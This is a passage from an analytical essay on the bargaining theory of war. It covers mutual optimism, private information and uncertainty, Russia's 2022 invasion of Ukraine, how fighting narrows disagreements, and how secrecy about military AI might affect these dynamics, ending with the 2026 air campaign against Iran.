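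This is the best statistical evidence that rational optimism can lead both sides into a destructive fight, but most of the fleets belonged to countries already at war. The admirals also could not negotiate. In theory, a weak fleet could have handed over a few ships in return for a safe escape, but the stronger fleet could have taken the ships and attacked anyway, and Lindsey knows of no such bargain. Governments in a crisis, by contrast, can keep making offers. The study shows what happens when the alternative to fighting is fixed, as in some of Fey and Ramsay's examples, but not how often governments with private information fail to reach a deal.

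### When neither side can predict the outcome

In their paper on war outcomes, Bas and Schub study uncertainty that the two rivals share. When several states are about equally powerful, nobody can be sure who would win a war between two of them, because any of the others might join in. If A, B and a third state each have a strength of 10, A's chance of beating B is 0.67 if the third state helps A and 0.33 if it helps B. If the third state's strength is only 1, those chances are about 0.52 and 0.48.

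Bas and Schub built a measure of this uncertainty that covers all the states that might matter to a conflict and gives more weight to powerful ones. They expected uncertain governments to be cautious, and their results support this. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) reports that raising uncertainty from the 10th to the 90th percentile lowered the probability of conflict from 15.6 to 9.7 percent. In a separate model of the number of conflicts starting each year, the same change lowered the expected number from about 11 to less than 1.

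The first of these estimates, a fall of about 40 percent, is far smaller than the second, a fall of more than 90 percent. The yearly totals are also hard to interpret because the global distribution of power changes slowly, as do many other things that affect how often states fight. Bas and Schub repeated the analysis for separate regions and again found fewer conflicts per year where uncertainty was high. But the link between regional uncertainty and the likelihood of a conflict was not statistically significant in some models.

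The simple bargaining model does not predict this caution. As with an untested weapon, only A's average chance of winning matters. If the third state is equally likely to join either side, that average is 0.50 whether the third state is strong or weak. With an all-or-nothing prize, this holds even for risk-averse leaders. The uncertainty discourages A only if its leaders dislike not knowing the odds, which Chicago Policy Review calls being "ambiguity-averse". Such leaders would value war less, which widens the bargaining range just as a higher cost of war does.

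These results are consistent with those on secret allies, since only a secret ally gives one side knowledge that the other lacks. But *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) argues that domestic political change in third countries makes rivals more likely to form inconsistent estimates of each other's strength and resolve, and so more likely to fight. Whether an unpredictable ally makes rivals cautious or leads them to disagree may depend on how much each side already knows about the ally's politics.

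### Measuring uncertainty more directly

Since 2020, researchers have tried to measure uncertainty without relying on the balance of power. In *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations* (2021), Kaplow and Gartzke built new measures from published estimates of countries' military capabilities. They used these measures to study why some armies are harder to assess than others, a question they found scholars had given little attention. They did not set out to test whether this uncertainty leads to war. Published estimates also reflect what outsiders find hard to judge, while a government may know the strength of its own forces or be just as uncertain about it.

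Internal government documents, such as the intelligence estimates that Irajpanah studied and the records of American crises that Schub studied, better reflect what a government actually believes. But these documents show what Americans thought of their opponents, and measuring mutual optimism would also require the opponents' estimates of themselves.

Alam's *Uncertainty and International Conflict* describes a project that estimates uncertainty statistically. Her model treats the start of a conflict as the product of two hidden processes, one creating information problems and the other commitment problems. The researcher sees only whether a conflict began and has to infer how much each process contributed. The model addresses a gap in the earlier studies, since Lindsey thinks researchers cannot test the two explanations separately using data on states. However, the researcher must assume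 which facts about states affect each process. If equality of power affects both, the data may not show how to divide its effect between them.

Some studies also assume that uncertainty is about the same in every case. Bas (2012), in *Measuring Uncertainty in International Relations*, shows that this can bias the results and offers a method that lets uncertainty vary. The assumption would be especially doubtful in a sample that included both armies that rely heavily on AI and armies that do not.

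### From secret treaties to secret software

Two differences between a secret AI advantage and a secret ally affect how far these results apply. An AI system can be slightly or greatly better than a rival thinks, whereas a treaty either exists or does not. The system's owner also may not know how it will perform in combat, while a state that signed a treaty knows its terms. Because the owner is unsure, the same amount of hidden strength should cause less disagreement when it comes from untested software than when it comes from an ally.

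The contrast is only partial, because allies can also fail to perform. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914 but stayed neutral, then joined their enemies the next year. Bas and Schub's measure counts an ally's full strength, although a careful government would have discounted that strength for the chance that the ally would not fight.

Secrecy about AI is also much more common than secret treaties were. Bas and Schub could compare the few pairs of states that had a secret ally with the many that did not. If every major army has secret AI systems, there may be no comparable pairs without them. Rivals will also expect each other to have them. In the table of secret allies, the estimates add up to 1 when each state has the hidden strength that the other expects. By the same reasoning, widespread secrecy about AI creates optimism only where a state is further ahead or further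 behind than its rival expects.

Annual data can capture alliances, which may last for years. But an advantage in AI may appear and vanish within months, and annual data would miss it. The usual index of national strength would miss the advantage however long it lasted, because it measures population, military personnel, military spending, energy use and steel production, but not software.

The hidden advantages Lindsey studies are more like AI, because a crew's skill varies by degrees, changes over time and is only partly known to its own admiral until a battle begins. His method also doesn't require anyone to reveal these advantages, so researchers could apply it to clashes between drone forces. If the visible number of drones predicted the winner when one side could not avoid the fight, but not when both could, that would suggest commanders were acting on private information. This would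 still be evidence about battles rather than the start of wars.

A direct test on governments would need four kinds of data:

- Dated estimates from both sides of how A's AI systems would perform, including A's estimate of its own systems.
- The same records for crises that ended peacefully.
- Results from later combat, to show whose estimate was right.
- Changes in secrecy that had nothing to do with plans for war, such as an accidental leak that revealed a capability to a rival.

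Governments keep records of the first two kinds but may not release them for decades. Until then, leaks are the most promising source, because a researcher could compare the same two rivals before and after a leak. There would still be few cases. Suppose a hidden AI advantage raised a pair of states' yearly chance of a dispute as much as mutual optimism did in the secret-alliance study, from 2.7 to 4.3 percent. A researcher would need about 2,000 yearly observations of pairs with such an advantage, and as many of pairs without one, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the 5 percent significance level. Twenty countries with advanced military AI form 190 pairs. If half had a large hidden advantage in any given year, collecting enough data would take more than twenty years.

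## Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Evidence of what governments expected of a war often takes decades to emerge, but some came out within months in this case because Ukrainian forces captured Russian orders. The orders leave little doubt that Moscow badly misjudged the balance of power. It is less clear whether the misjudgement caused the war, or whether it came from anything Ukraine was hiding.

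### What the governments expected

*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the Russian plan from captured orders. Russia meant to complete the invasion in ten days and be ready to annex the country by August. One Russian tank army expected to be dealing with "individual scattered units" by day ten. The planners assumed that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 more troops, and they prepared no alternative in case they were wrong.

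Two of the report's four authors took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and much of the evidence is still secret, so they call the report testimony rather than scholarship. The captured orders are stronger evidence than the report's account of Ukraine's thinking.

General Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces, had assured the planners that his army would win. In surveys by the FSB, the Russian security service, Ukrainians appeared politically apathetic and distrustful of their leaders. After massing troops near Ukraine in spring 2021, the Kremlin had concluded from the Western reaction that it could prepare an invasion faster than Ukraine's partners could send help.

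Until days before the invasion, Ukrainian intelligence thought the main attack would come in Donbas, the eastern region where the two sides had been fighting since 2014, and probably not until early summer. The army kept about half of its combat brigades there. Ukrainian officers judged that the Russian force north of Kyiv was too small to take the city, and intercepted messages showed that its soldiers did not think they were going to war, so the officers concluded that the force was a diversion. They were largely right that it was weak but wrong to assume that Russia's leaders could see this too. Ukraine ordered troops towards Kyiv only about seven hours before the invasion.

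The American and British governments correctly predicted the invasion and published their intelligence, partly to deter it. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) calls this a unique case study in the use of warning intelligence. Yet American officials expected Ukraine to lose quickly. Two weeks before the invasion, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. A senator later pressed the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency about such forecasts, and the director replied that his agency had been "really focused on the Russian forces".

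Fearon thought that leaders were more often unsure of a rival's resolve than of its strength. In 2022, by contrast, Washington knew that Russia was willing to fight but misjudged how well it would fight. Spies can learn a government's plans from its documents and conversations, but no document in Moscow recorded how the army would perform.

### How many experts were wrong

*The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024) examined 181 pieces of published research and commentary. It found that the leading experts were remarkably united and confident in predicting a quick Russian victory. One said that Russia could devastate Ukraine's forces in the east within 30 to 40 minutes.

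*Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (Renz 2023) had already rejected earlier versions of this charge. Renz counts as experts only people who know Russian and have a record of research on the Russian military, and she finds no consensus among them that Russia would win quickly. Many had warned for years against exaggerating Russia's strength. She blames the exaggeration on politicians and pundits who had ignored the Russian army until it seized Crimea in 2014 and then overcorrected.

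The two accounts differ partly because they count different people. But War on the Rocks' *Strange Debacle* (2022) also says that most defence analysts and Russia experts had expected a quick Russian win, which suggests that Renz's cautious specialists were either few or not very vocal. Nobody disputes that senior American officials held the mistaken view, and it was their beliefs that affected policy. Cohen and O'Brien argue that pessimism about Ukraine's chances limited the military aid it received before the invasion, which would mean that the forecast itself left Ukraine weaker.

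### What the force comparisons left out

Pre-war analysts relied heavily on national totals of troops and aircraft. Zabrodskyi and colleagues later published tank and artillery figures for the start of the war, based on data from Ukraine's general staff.

| | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active troops | 900,000 | 209,000 | 4.3 to 1 |
| Reservists | 2 million | 900,000 | 2.2 to 1 |
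| Combat aircraft | 1,857 | 160 | 11.6 to 1 |
| Tanks (Russian invasion force only) | 2,800 | 900 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Artillery guns | 2,433 | 1,176 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Rocket launchers | 3,547 | 1,680 | 2.1 to 1 |

Some of these figures describe forces that Russia never sent. The military historian Hew Strachan, who wrote the prologue to Cohen and O'Brien's report, notes that Russia had about 175,000 troops on the border, fewer than Ukraine's total number of active troops.

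North of Kyiv, where Ukraine had placed few troops, the Russians had an advantage of 12 to 1 and still failed to take the city, so a more accurate count of forces would not have been enough to predict the outcome. Most Russian units had received their orders a day or less before the invasion. They lacked fuel, food, ammunition and working communications, and some of their maps were so old that whole towns were missing. Units crowded onto the same roads and blocked them. Many soldiers drove into towns with their weapons unloaded.

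CSIS's *Russia’s Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, an early post-mortem, likewise blames poor planning, logistical problems and low combat readiness. Cohen and O'Brien found that pre-war analysts said little about Russian logistics and almost never used the word "corruption" about Russia's army, though they used it often about Ukraine. Major think tanks published fewer than five reports that considered a possible war from Ukraine's side. British officers who had trained Ukrainian troops wrote reports, but the British government filed them as records of defence cooperation and did not use them to judge how well Ukraine would fight.

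Renz replies that specialists knew about Russia's corruption and poor morale but could not measure their effects. The same faults had not stopped Russia from getting what it wanted in Crimea and Syria, so they did not reliably predict failure.

Numbers also mattered more as the war went on. Ukraine had enough artillery ammunition for just over six weeks of intense fighting. By June, Russia was firing about ten times as much as Ukraine and gaining ground in Donbas.

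### Whether Ukraine was hiding its strength

In *Why a Settlement in Ukraine Remains Out of Reach*, Sticher treats Putin's apparent miscalculation as a textbook example of imperfect information. Suppose Moscow gave itself a 95 percent chance of victory and expected war to cost it 5 percent of the value of what was in dispute. It would then accept no less than 90 percent of that value in a settlement. If Kyiv put Russia's chance at 60 percent and its own cost of war at 15 percent, it would concede at most 75 percent, so no deal could satisfy both. Had Moscow shared Kyiv's estimate of Russia's chance, it would have accepted 55 percent, and a deal would have been possible.

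Private information can explain Moscow's 95 percent only if Ukraine knew something about itself that Russia did not, and to some extent it did. Ukraine's modernised radars could track about 300 aircraft at once, compared with 32 for the Soviet model they replaced, and the Russian air force had not fully understood the improvement. Ukrainian junior officers had also spent months studying the Russian positions opposite them and planning how to defeat them.

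Ukraine could not easily prove its military strength before the invasion. It saved most of its mobile air defences from the first strikes by moving them, and explaining that plan beforehand would have helped Russia find them. China faced the same dilemma in Korea in 1950. Ukraine's assurances also did little to convince others. The Ukrainian military's "calm confidence" was a possible sign of hidden strength, but one pre-war report, quoted by Cohen and O'Brien, called it "difficult to understand".

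Ukraine's statements were also inconsistent. In December 2021, *The New York Times* reported that Ukrainian commanders said a Russian invasion would overwhelm them. They may have meant it, but a country that wants to look strong to its enemy also has a reason to look weak when it asks its friends for weapons, and Moscow could read both messages.

But Ukraine did not know its full strength either. Its commanders feared that Russian artillery would cut off their supplies, and on the second day they were far from sure they could stop the advance on Kyiv. Part of the force that defended the city did not exist before the invasion. The army formed new battalions from reservists, cadets and the staff of its military academies, while civilians joined territorial defence units. No government could have known in advance how many people would come forward. Their willingness to fight was a form of resolve,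 but it also raised Ukraine's chance of winning by filling new units, so hidden capability and hidden resolve are hard to separate in this case.

### Whether Russia misread its own army

Moscow could also have reached 95 percent by overrating its own forces, in which case Ukraine's secrets would matter less. There is good evidence that it did. Zabrodskyi and colleagues describe a military culture that rewards dishonest reporting. In the first days of the war, Russian commanders presumed that any attack ordered and carried out had succeeded unless they had direct evidence that it had failed. Renz cites a warning from 2016 that Russian intelligence officers felt they had to sugar-coat their reports to please Putin or risk dismissal.

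Secrecy made it even less likely that bad news would reach the top. A very small group drew up the plan, and some deputy heads of branches in the General Staff learned of it only days before the invasion. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found no sign that anyone independent had tested the plan's assumptions.

The bargaining model treats a state as one actor that knows its own strength or at least knows how unsure it is. Russian officers may have known about missing equipment and untrained crews while the Kremlin did not. If so, one part of the government kept information from another, and this would have misled Putin even if Ukraine had hidden nothing. Mitzen and Schweller's term "misplaced certainty" fits his position better than "self-uncertainty", because leaders who recognised their uncertainty would have wanted a fallback plan.

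Ukraine was badly placed to correct this mistake. Putin would have had no reason to believe a Ukrainian warning that his army was weaker than it looked. Ukrainian intelligence had intercepts showing that the Russian troops north of Kyiv were unprepared, but took them as a sign that no serious attack was coming there.

Western analysts also overestimated Russia's military, though they had no need to please Putin, so fear of him cannot fully explain the mistake. They had watched the same choreographed exercises and drawn similar conclusions from Russia's air campaign in Syria.

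Some of the army's weakness also came from the invasion plan. Russian leaders hid the plan from their own troops to deceive Ukraine, and the deception worked, but the troops arrived unready to fight. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the plan could have succeeded if the army had carried it out competently. So an honest inspection in January might have found the army more capable than it proved to be in the February invasion.

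### A strong state and a weak one that both expect to win

By one standard index, Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities. In *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, Debs (2024) asks how two such unequal states could both rationally see a way to win.

In his model, a strong state A and a weaker state B bargain over a prize in each of two periods. A makes an offer, and if B refuses they fight. A decisive victory gives the winner the prize in both periods. If the fighting is indecisive, A makes a new offer in the second period. Each state knows its own capability and resolve but is unsure of the other's.

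Under certain conditions, the strong state, A, starts with a harsh offer that the weak state, B, accepts only if B lacks both capability and resolve. A doubts B's capability and hopes that if B refuses, it will collapse in the first campaign, so that A never has to make concessions. B refuses because it doubts A's resolve and hopes to survive that campaign and then find that A won't keep fighting.

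Suppose that after B refuses, A still thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B is fragile, since a fragile B might refuse out of resolve. A fragile B would have a 90 percent chance of collapsing in the first campaign, and a sturdy B a 20 percent chance. A therefore sees a 69 percent chance of a quick victory (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). B knows that it is sturdy and gives itself an 80 percent chance of surviving the first campaign. If B also thinks there is a 60 percent chance that A will then tire and offer good terms, it sees a 48 percent chance of getting those terms (0.8 × 0.6). The two outcomes cannot both happen, but the two states' estimates add up to 117 percent.

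Debs's main case is the Pacific War, in which Japan hoped that heavy casualties would make the United States settle. He discusses Ukraine only at the beginning and end of the paper. Moscow fits his account of the strong state well, since it planned on Ukraine collapsing. As evidence about Kyiv, he cites General Valery Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, who admitted in 2023 that he had been wrong to think Russia's losses would make it stop. "In any other country such casualties would have stopped the war," Zaluzhny said.

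The remark shows that a Ukrainian leader doubted Russia's resolve during the war, but not that this doubt led Kyiv to refuse Russian terms in February 2022, when it was not expecting the attack that came. The model also assumes that A draws reasonable conclusions from what it knows. If officials were giving Putin false reports, his confidence had a cause that the model leaves out.

### Fear of what Ukraine would become

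The main rival explanation is a commitment problem. Ukraine was moving closer to the West and building up its forces. American, British and Canadian teams were training its soldiers, it had doubled its number of artillery battalions by 2019, and its first battalion of Neptune anti-ship missiles was due in April 2022. Kyiv could not convincingly promise to stay weak or stay out of Western alliances. If the Russian government expected to have less leverage every year, it had a reason to attack early.

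In *Commitment problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, Bradley Smith argues that the logic of commitment problems helps explain decisions by both the Russian and Ukrainian governments, and that it exposes flaws in the claim that NATO provoked the invasion. Ukraine had reason to distrust a bargain with Russia. In 1994 it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia and other countries, and in 2014 Russia took Crimea.

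Debs finds that this kind of distrust does not cause war in his model, because a weak state that expects new demands later asks for more at the start. But Ukraine could hardly have asked for enough if Russia wanted control of the Ukrainian state. *Bargaining with Blood*, from the Brussels School of Governance, goes further and argues that both sides saw Ukrainian sovereignty as indivisible, though it also points to incomplete information about capabilities and resolve.

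The ten-day plan is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the commitment argument. Leaders who expected Ukraine to collapse in ten days cannot have been very impressed by its eight years of military reform. For the commitment argument to hold, they must have feared what the West might do in Ukraine later.

Misjudgement may also have made the commitment problem look worse. Suppose Moscow expected its chance of victory to fall from 95 percent in 2022 to 60 percent in a few years. Waiting would seem to lower its chance by 35 points. If its true chance in 2022 was only 65 percent, waiting would have lowered it by 5 points, which might not have been worth a war to prevent. In that case, it would take both misjudgement and the commitment problem to explain the invasion.

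*The Alliance Dilemma and the Onset of War* (Rosa and Benati, 2025) adds the United States and NATO as a third player alongside Russia and Ukraine. Moscow misjudged them too, and even perfect knowledge of Ukraine's army would not have corrected that mistake. Zabrodskyi and colleagues say Moscow's confidence that it would avoid significant international interference was an important reason for the invasion.

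All these readings predict the war, so the fact that it happened does not show which is right. Russia also massed troops near Ukraine in spring 2021 but did not invade, although its leaders presumably thought just as highly of their army then. Overconfidence was therefore probably not enough by itself, and something else must have changed, such as a fear about the future or a new belief about the Western response. Records of what Putin heard and believed in both years would help, but Moscow is unlikely to release them soon.

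The case shows that governments can disagree about a war even when the imbalance of power between them is large and visible. The Russian and Ukrainian armies had fought each other for eight years within view of satellites, and analysts had published detailed counts of their equipment.

### Counting AI-enabled forces

One of Ukraine's advantages was software, which would not have appeared in a count of its guns. Before the invasion, Ukrainian artillery had adopted Kropyva, a digital mapping and fire-control system. Zabrodskyi and colleagues report that it cut the time artillery units needed to deploy by 80 percent and the time needed to destroy an unplanned target by two thirds. These figures don't measure Kropyva's effect on the outcome of battles, but massed fire from two artillery brigades did much to stop the advance on Kyiv.

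A rival can learn about as much from counting an AI-enabled army's chips, drones or licensed users as an analyst could from counting Russian tanks in 2021. These totals may be a good guide to who can keep up a long war, as Ukraine's shortage of shells showed, but a poor guide to the first weeks, which matter most to a government planning a quick victory.

A government can also misjudge its own AI-enabled forces. A ministry may know how many brigades have an AI targeting system but not how many can use it under jamming, especially if commanders lose promotions for admitting that theirs cannot. Automatic logs could help because they record failures without relying on an officer to report them. But someone still has to pass the logs upwards, and in Russia's case honest reports about trucks and maps apparently did not reach the people who decided to invade.

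## Fighting as a source of information

By the end of March 2022 Russia's ten-day plan had failed, and Moscow could no longer expect Ukraine to collapse. If only overconfidence had ruled out a deal, one should have become possible within weeks, but the war went on for years. The war's length is hard to explain with any theory that attributes war to disagreement about strength, because fighting should resolve the disagreement and the war should then end.

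The theory's account of how wars end comes from Slantchev (2003), *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*. He argues that fighting stops being useful once the two sides no longer learn anything from it, because by then they agree closely enough about their prospects to settle. They only need to agree on roughly how likely each outcome is, not on who would win. If both sides give side A a 60 percent chance of winning, they can divide the prize on that basis, even though side B might have won had they fought on. This would explain why few wars end with one side's complete defeat.

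### How battles narrow a disagreement

As a hypothetical example, suppose A has a fixed chance of winning each battle, but neither side knows what it is. A starts out as confident as if it had already won eight battles out of ten, while B starts out as if A had won only two out of ten. These beliefs can be written as the distributions Beta(8,2) and Beta(2,8), which have means of 0.8 and 0.2.

Each side then adds every new battle to its count. If A wins k of the first n battles, A's estimate becomes (8 + k)/(10 + n) and B's becomes (2 + k)/(10 + n). The difference is 6/(10 + n), which doesn't depend on k, so the gap closes at the same speed whoever wins.

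If these estimates are the chances of winning the whole war, and war costs each side 0.10, a deal exists once the gap between the estimates is no larger than the total cost of 0.20. This takes 20 battles in the table, which assumes that A wins half of them.

| Battles fought | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Gap | Least A accepts | Most B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
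| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The battle results determine the terms. If A had won 15 of the first 20 battles, the only possible deal would give it 0.67 instead of 0.50.

Treating a battle like a war overstates how fast the two sides learn, because a small edge in each battle adds up over a campaign. If a state had to get three victories ahead of its enemy to win the war, the two sides would need to fight about 70 battles, with the wins split evenly, before a deal became possible.

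So far, old battles have counted as much as new ones. Suppose instead that both armies change their software so often that only the last ten battles help predict the next one. The gap then falls to 6/20, or 0.30, and stays there however long they fight, so a deal never becomes possible. They would need at least 20 relevant battles to reach one.

The remaining gap therefore depends on how many battles the armies fight before the software changes. If they fight once a week and battles go out of date after ten weeks, the gap stops shrinking at 0.30. If they fight every day, they have 70 relevant battles and the gap falls below 0.08. The gap stalls only if the two sides' pre-war beliefs do not also go out of date. A's confidence should fade if it came from trials of software that A has since replaced, but it could last if it came from a general belief that A has better engineers.

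### What a refused offer adds

In Slantchev's model, the two sides learn from both talks and battles, whereas in the illustration neither learns anything from how the other negotiates. S and D fight one battle at a time over a series of military objectives, and a side that takes them all gets the whole prize. D knows its chance of winning each battle, while S thinks D could be weak, moderately strong or very strong. The two sides take turns making offers, and each refusal leads to another battle.

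D cannot fake the results of a battle. If D is weak but negotiates as if it were strong, it will keep losing, and S will notice. But luck also affects battles, so S can never completely rule out any level of strength from the results alone. D's refusal of an offer can be more precise evidence, but D chooses whether to refuse.

Suppose S thinks D is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong D wins 60 percent of battles, and a weak D wins 30 percent. If D wins the next battle, S's estimate that D is strong rises from 50 to 67 percent. Suppose instead that S makes an offer that a strong D would always refuse. If a weak D would always accept it, a refusal raises the estimate to 100 percent. If a weak D would bluff by refusing half the time, a refusal raises the estimate only to 67 percent, the same as one lost battle.

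In Slantchev's original solution, a weak D accepts S's first offer, a moderately strong D makes a counteroffer that S accepts, and a very strong D makes a demand it knows S will refuse, to show that it can withstand another battle. Slantchev (2006) corrected a mistake in this proof in a note with the same title. Making an acceptable counteroffer reveals that D is only moderately strong, so a patient D of this type would rather imitate a very strong one. In the corrected version, patient Ds of both types make demands that S refuses, and S tells them apart by how they respond to its next offer. D therefore has more trouble proving its strength through bargaining than the original article suggested.

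Slantchev also argues that a state may start a war without expecting to win. If S overestimates a weak D's strength, D can fight briefly and settle for more than S would have given it with full information, even though D would certainly lose a long war.

Powell (2004), in *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting*, models war as a costly process in which either state may collapse, and compares uncertainty about costs with uncertainty about the distribution of power. One state, D, has private information. The other, S, makes all the offers and improves them after each refusal. When D is hiding only its cost of war, S cannot commit to delaying a better offer after D refuses one. Even a D that is reluctant to fight will wait for the better offer, so S might as well make it almost at once. If S can make enough offers before the first battle, no battle takes place. When D is hiding its strength,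 at least one battle may be unavoidable, and S learns from both the battle and the refusals.

A little fighting can also make war more likely. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) shows that a limited number of noisy signals about strength can leave the risk of war higher than no signals at all. In the earlier ultimatum example, S gambles on a low offer whenever it thinks D is less than 60 percent likely to be strong. If S puts the probability at 65 percent, it makes the safe offer and there is no war. Suppose S first watches a skirmish that a strong D would win 60 percent of the time and a weak D 40 percent. If D loses, S's estimate falls to 55 percent and S gambles. The skirmish therefore raises the overall risk of war from zero to 26 percent. With enough skirmishes S would learn the truth and the risk would fall again, but a border clash or a short air campaign may provide only a few signals.

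### How long wars last and what ends them

Slantchev (2003), in *How Initiators End Their Wars?*, presented early results showing that 104 interstate wars lasted 14 months on average, but half ended in less than six months. This is roughly what one would expect if fighting in most wars reveals information quickly. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports a longer average of 2.1 years for the 38 interstate wars since 1946.

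Slantchev measured uncertainty by the balance between the two sides' troop numbers, assuming that evenly matched states are less sure who would win. Going from extreme inequality to equality roughly tripled a war's expected length. But equal armies would take longer to beat each other even if both sides knew everything. Reed's work on onset has the same weakness. The model also did worst on the longest wars, which most need explaining. Its typical error was under four months, but its longest prediction was 52 months, while the longest war lasted 103.

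He also found that initiators do worse in long wars, as expected if they start out too optimistic and gradually learn that they must offer more. For an initiator with an even chance of coming out ahead in a short war, two more years of predicted fighting would cut that chance to about 17 percent, though the estimate is imprecise and anything from 3 to 41 percent fits the data. Slantchev predicted each war's length from facts such as terrain and troop numbers, so the result cannot come from setbacks making wars longer, but difficult terrain might both prolong a war and favour the defender. *How initiators end their wars*, the article that followed in 2004, covers wars from 1816 to 1991, reports support for both findings, and also finds that information gained during a war outweighs what was available beforehand.

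Weisiger (*Learning from the Battlefield*, 2016) comes closer to observing the learning itself. He collected data on when each participant's battle deaths occurred in every interstate war on the standard Correlates of War list. Settlement became more likely after more extensive fighting, and countries were more likely to make concessions after their battlefield results worsened. Short bursts of intense fighting did not promote settlement.

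The first two findings would also make sense if states gave in because they were exhausted or losing. The third is harder to explain that way, since a burst of casualties should push an exhausted state towards peace. The third finding fits the Beta illustration, where the gap depends on the total number of battles, not how recent they were.

Weisiger also finds that governments sometimes learn by changing leaders, especially in autocracies. Leaders with no political ties to whoever was in power when the war began are more likely to take office when the war is going badly, and more likely to end it.

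*Settling It on the Field* (Ramsay 2008) studied 379 observations of battles from twentieth-century wars and found a less regular pattern. The chance that a war ends with a given battle rises over the first 30 to 40 days of combat, then falls for a long time, and finally climbs steeply. If the two sides were simply converging on the truth, it should rise more or less throughout. Ramsay suggests that states that were bluffing drop out early, leaving determined ones that fight until one is exhausted. He also found no clear effect of single shocking victories. But his data come mostly from wars involving Western powers and Israel, and the link between days of combat and the chance of a war ending is no longer statistically significant when he controls for differences between wars and decades. Weisiger's study covers more wars, so there is still a case for some learning, but Ramsay's results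 are a reason to doubt that it is steady.

### Why some wars outlast the learning

*Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin 2021) asks how private information could keep a war going for years when the two sides can exchange offers every week. The answer depends on what information is private. If it is about costs and the sides exchange offers monthly, a typical war in the model lasts less than two months and cannot last more than three. With daily offers, it ends within three days.

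Private information about strength can last much longer. In one modeled case, one side, S, would need three years on average to crush the other, D, if D were weak, and could never crush a strong D. For as long as they fight, the two sides together lose the equivalent of a tenth of what they are fighting over. If war breaks out, it lasts 3.4 years on average and can last nearly nine. S learns mainly by seeing that D has not collapsed, and no battle can speed that up much.

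Their model also explains why warring governments often stop making serious offers. In the ultimatum example, a strong D will not take less than 0.5, and S would rather fight than concede more than 0.4 to a D it knew to be weak. If S offered 0.45 and D accepted, S would learn that D was weak and go back to war. A weak D can foresee this, so it has no reason to accept. When neither side can commit to such deals, S may spend long periods making offers that both sides know D will refuse. Then, once D has survived long enough, S suddenly offers terms that even a strong D would take. Fearon and Jin think this matches the historical record, in which governments hold to incompatible war aims for years and then abruptly turn to a peace conference.

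*Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming hidden strength. In Slantchev's model, states must take turns making offers, so each delay brings a fixed loss. If they can instead make or accept an offer at any moment, both hold to extreme demands until much of the war has been fought, each hoping the other will give in. They become less uncertain over time but do not use what they learn to narrow their differences.

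Fighting may never fully reveal some private information. *Slow to Learn* considers a state that does not know how much its enemy wants to conquer it, and finds that the state does not fully learn this by bargaining while fighting. The enemy's battlefield results show its capabilities but are a poor guide to what it would do after a ceasefire.

Other long wars may have little to do with information. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger argues that leaders who expect an easy victory usually learn otherwise quickly and with fairly low losses. He attributes the most destructive wars to mistrust, which more fighting does not resolve.

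Slantchev also allows that innovation during a war can delay a settlement by changing the strength that the two sides are trying to estimate. A state that has become stronger will demand more and reject terms it would once have accepted, although a weak enemy may give in sooner.

### Adaptation in Ukraine

It became clear in the first weeks of the war in Ukraine that the country would not collapse, but later changes in weapons repeatedly created new uncertainty. For example, both armies used jamming against drones, but during 2024 they began to fly drones guided through fibre-optic cables, which jamming does not affect. Even a careful study of jamming in 2023 would have been a poor guide to drone losses in 2025.

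Even so, the two governments were not necessarily stuck as in the illustration. With fighting almost every day along a long front, each side could watch thousands of drone attacks before the next change, more than enough to agree on how well a given drone worked. It was harder to learn which side would adapt faster the next year, because each round of measure and countermeasure supplies only one observation about that. If A and B started as far apart on this question as they do in the illustration, six rounds would still leave a gap of 6/16, or about 0.38.

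The length of the war is weak evidence for this explanation, though. Fear of what Russia would do after a ceasefire could have prolonged the war just as well, and so could a dispute over sovereignty on which neither side was willing to compromise.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The American and Israeli air campaign that began on 28 February 2026 was a large public test of AI-assisted targeting. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines video, radar, intercepted signals and other data. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed yet again, even with AI's help.

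In the opening weeks the campaign hit around 500 targets a day, about 2 percent of the US Air Force's goal of 1,000 an hour. Arquilla calculates that 500 a day leaves just under three minutes to consider each target, too little for the person who must approve the strike. His figure assumes that officers consider targets one after another. Several teams working at once could each take longer, so we can't infer from the strike rate alone that they were rushed.

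His account of the first day is stronger evidence. An air strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school killed 150 people, 120 of them children. The school is next to a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the targeting data came from before the school opened a decade earlier. People remained responsible for the decision to strike, but nobody checked it against recent satellite images. Over the following weeks, strikes also hit nearly two dozen other schools and 10 hospitals.

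These facts bear on different parts of a state's strength. The daily total shows that the campaign could strike on a large scale, though it also reflects the supply of aircraft and bombs and the weakness of Iran's defences. The school case shows that a fast system can act on old data and that human approval may not catch the error. Arquilla's verdict of failure is about what bombing can achieve politically, which even a perfect targeting system might not have changed.

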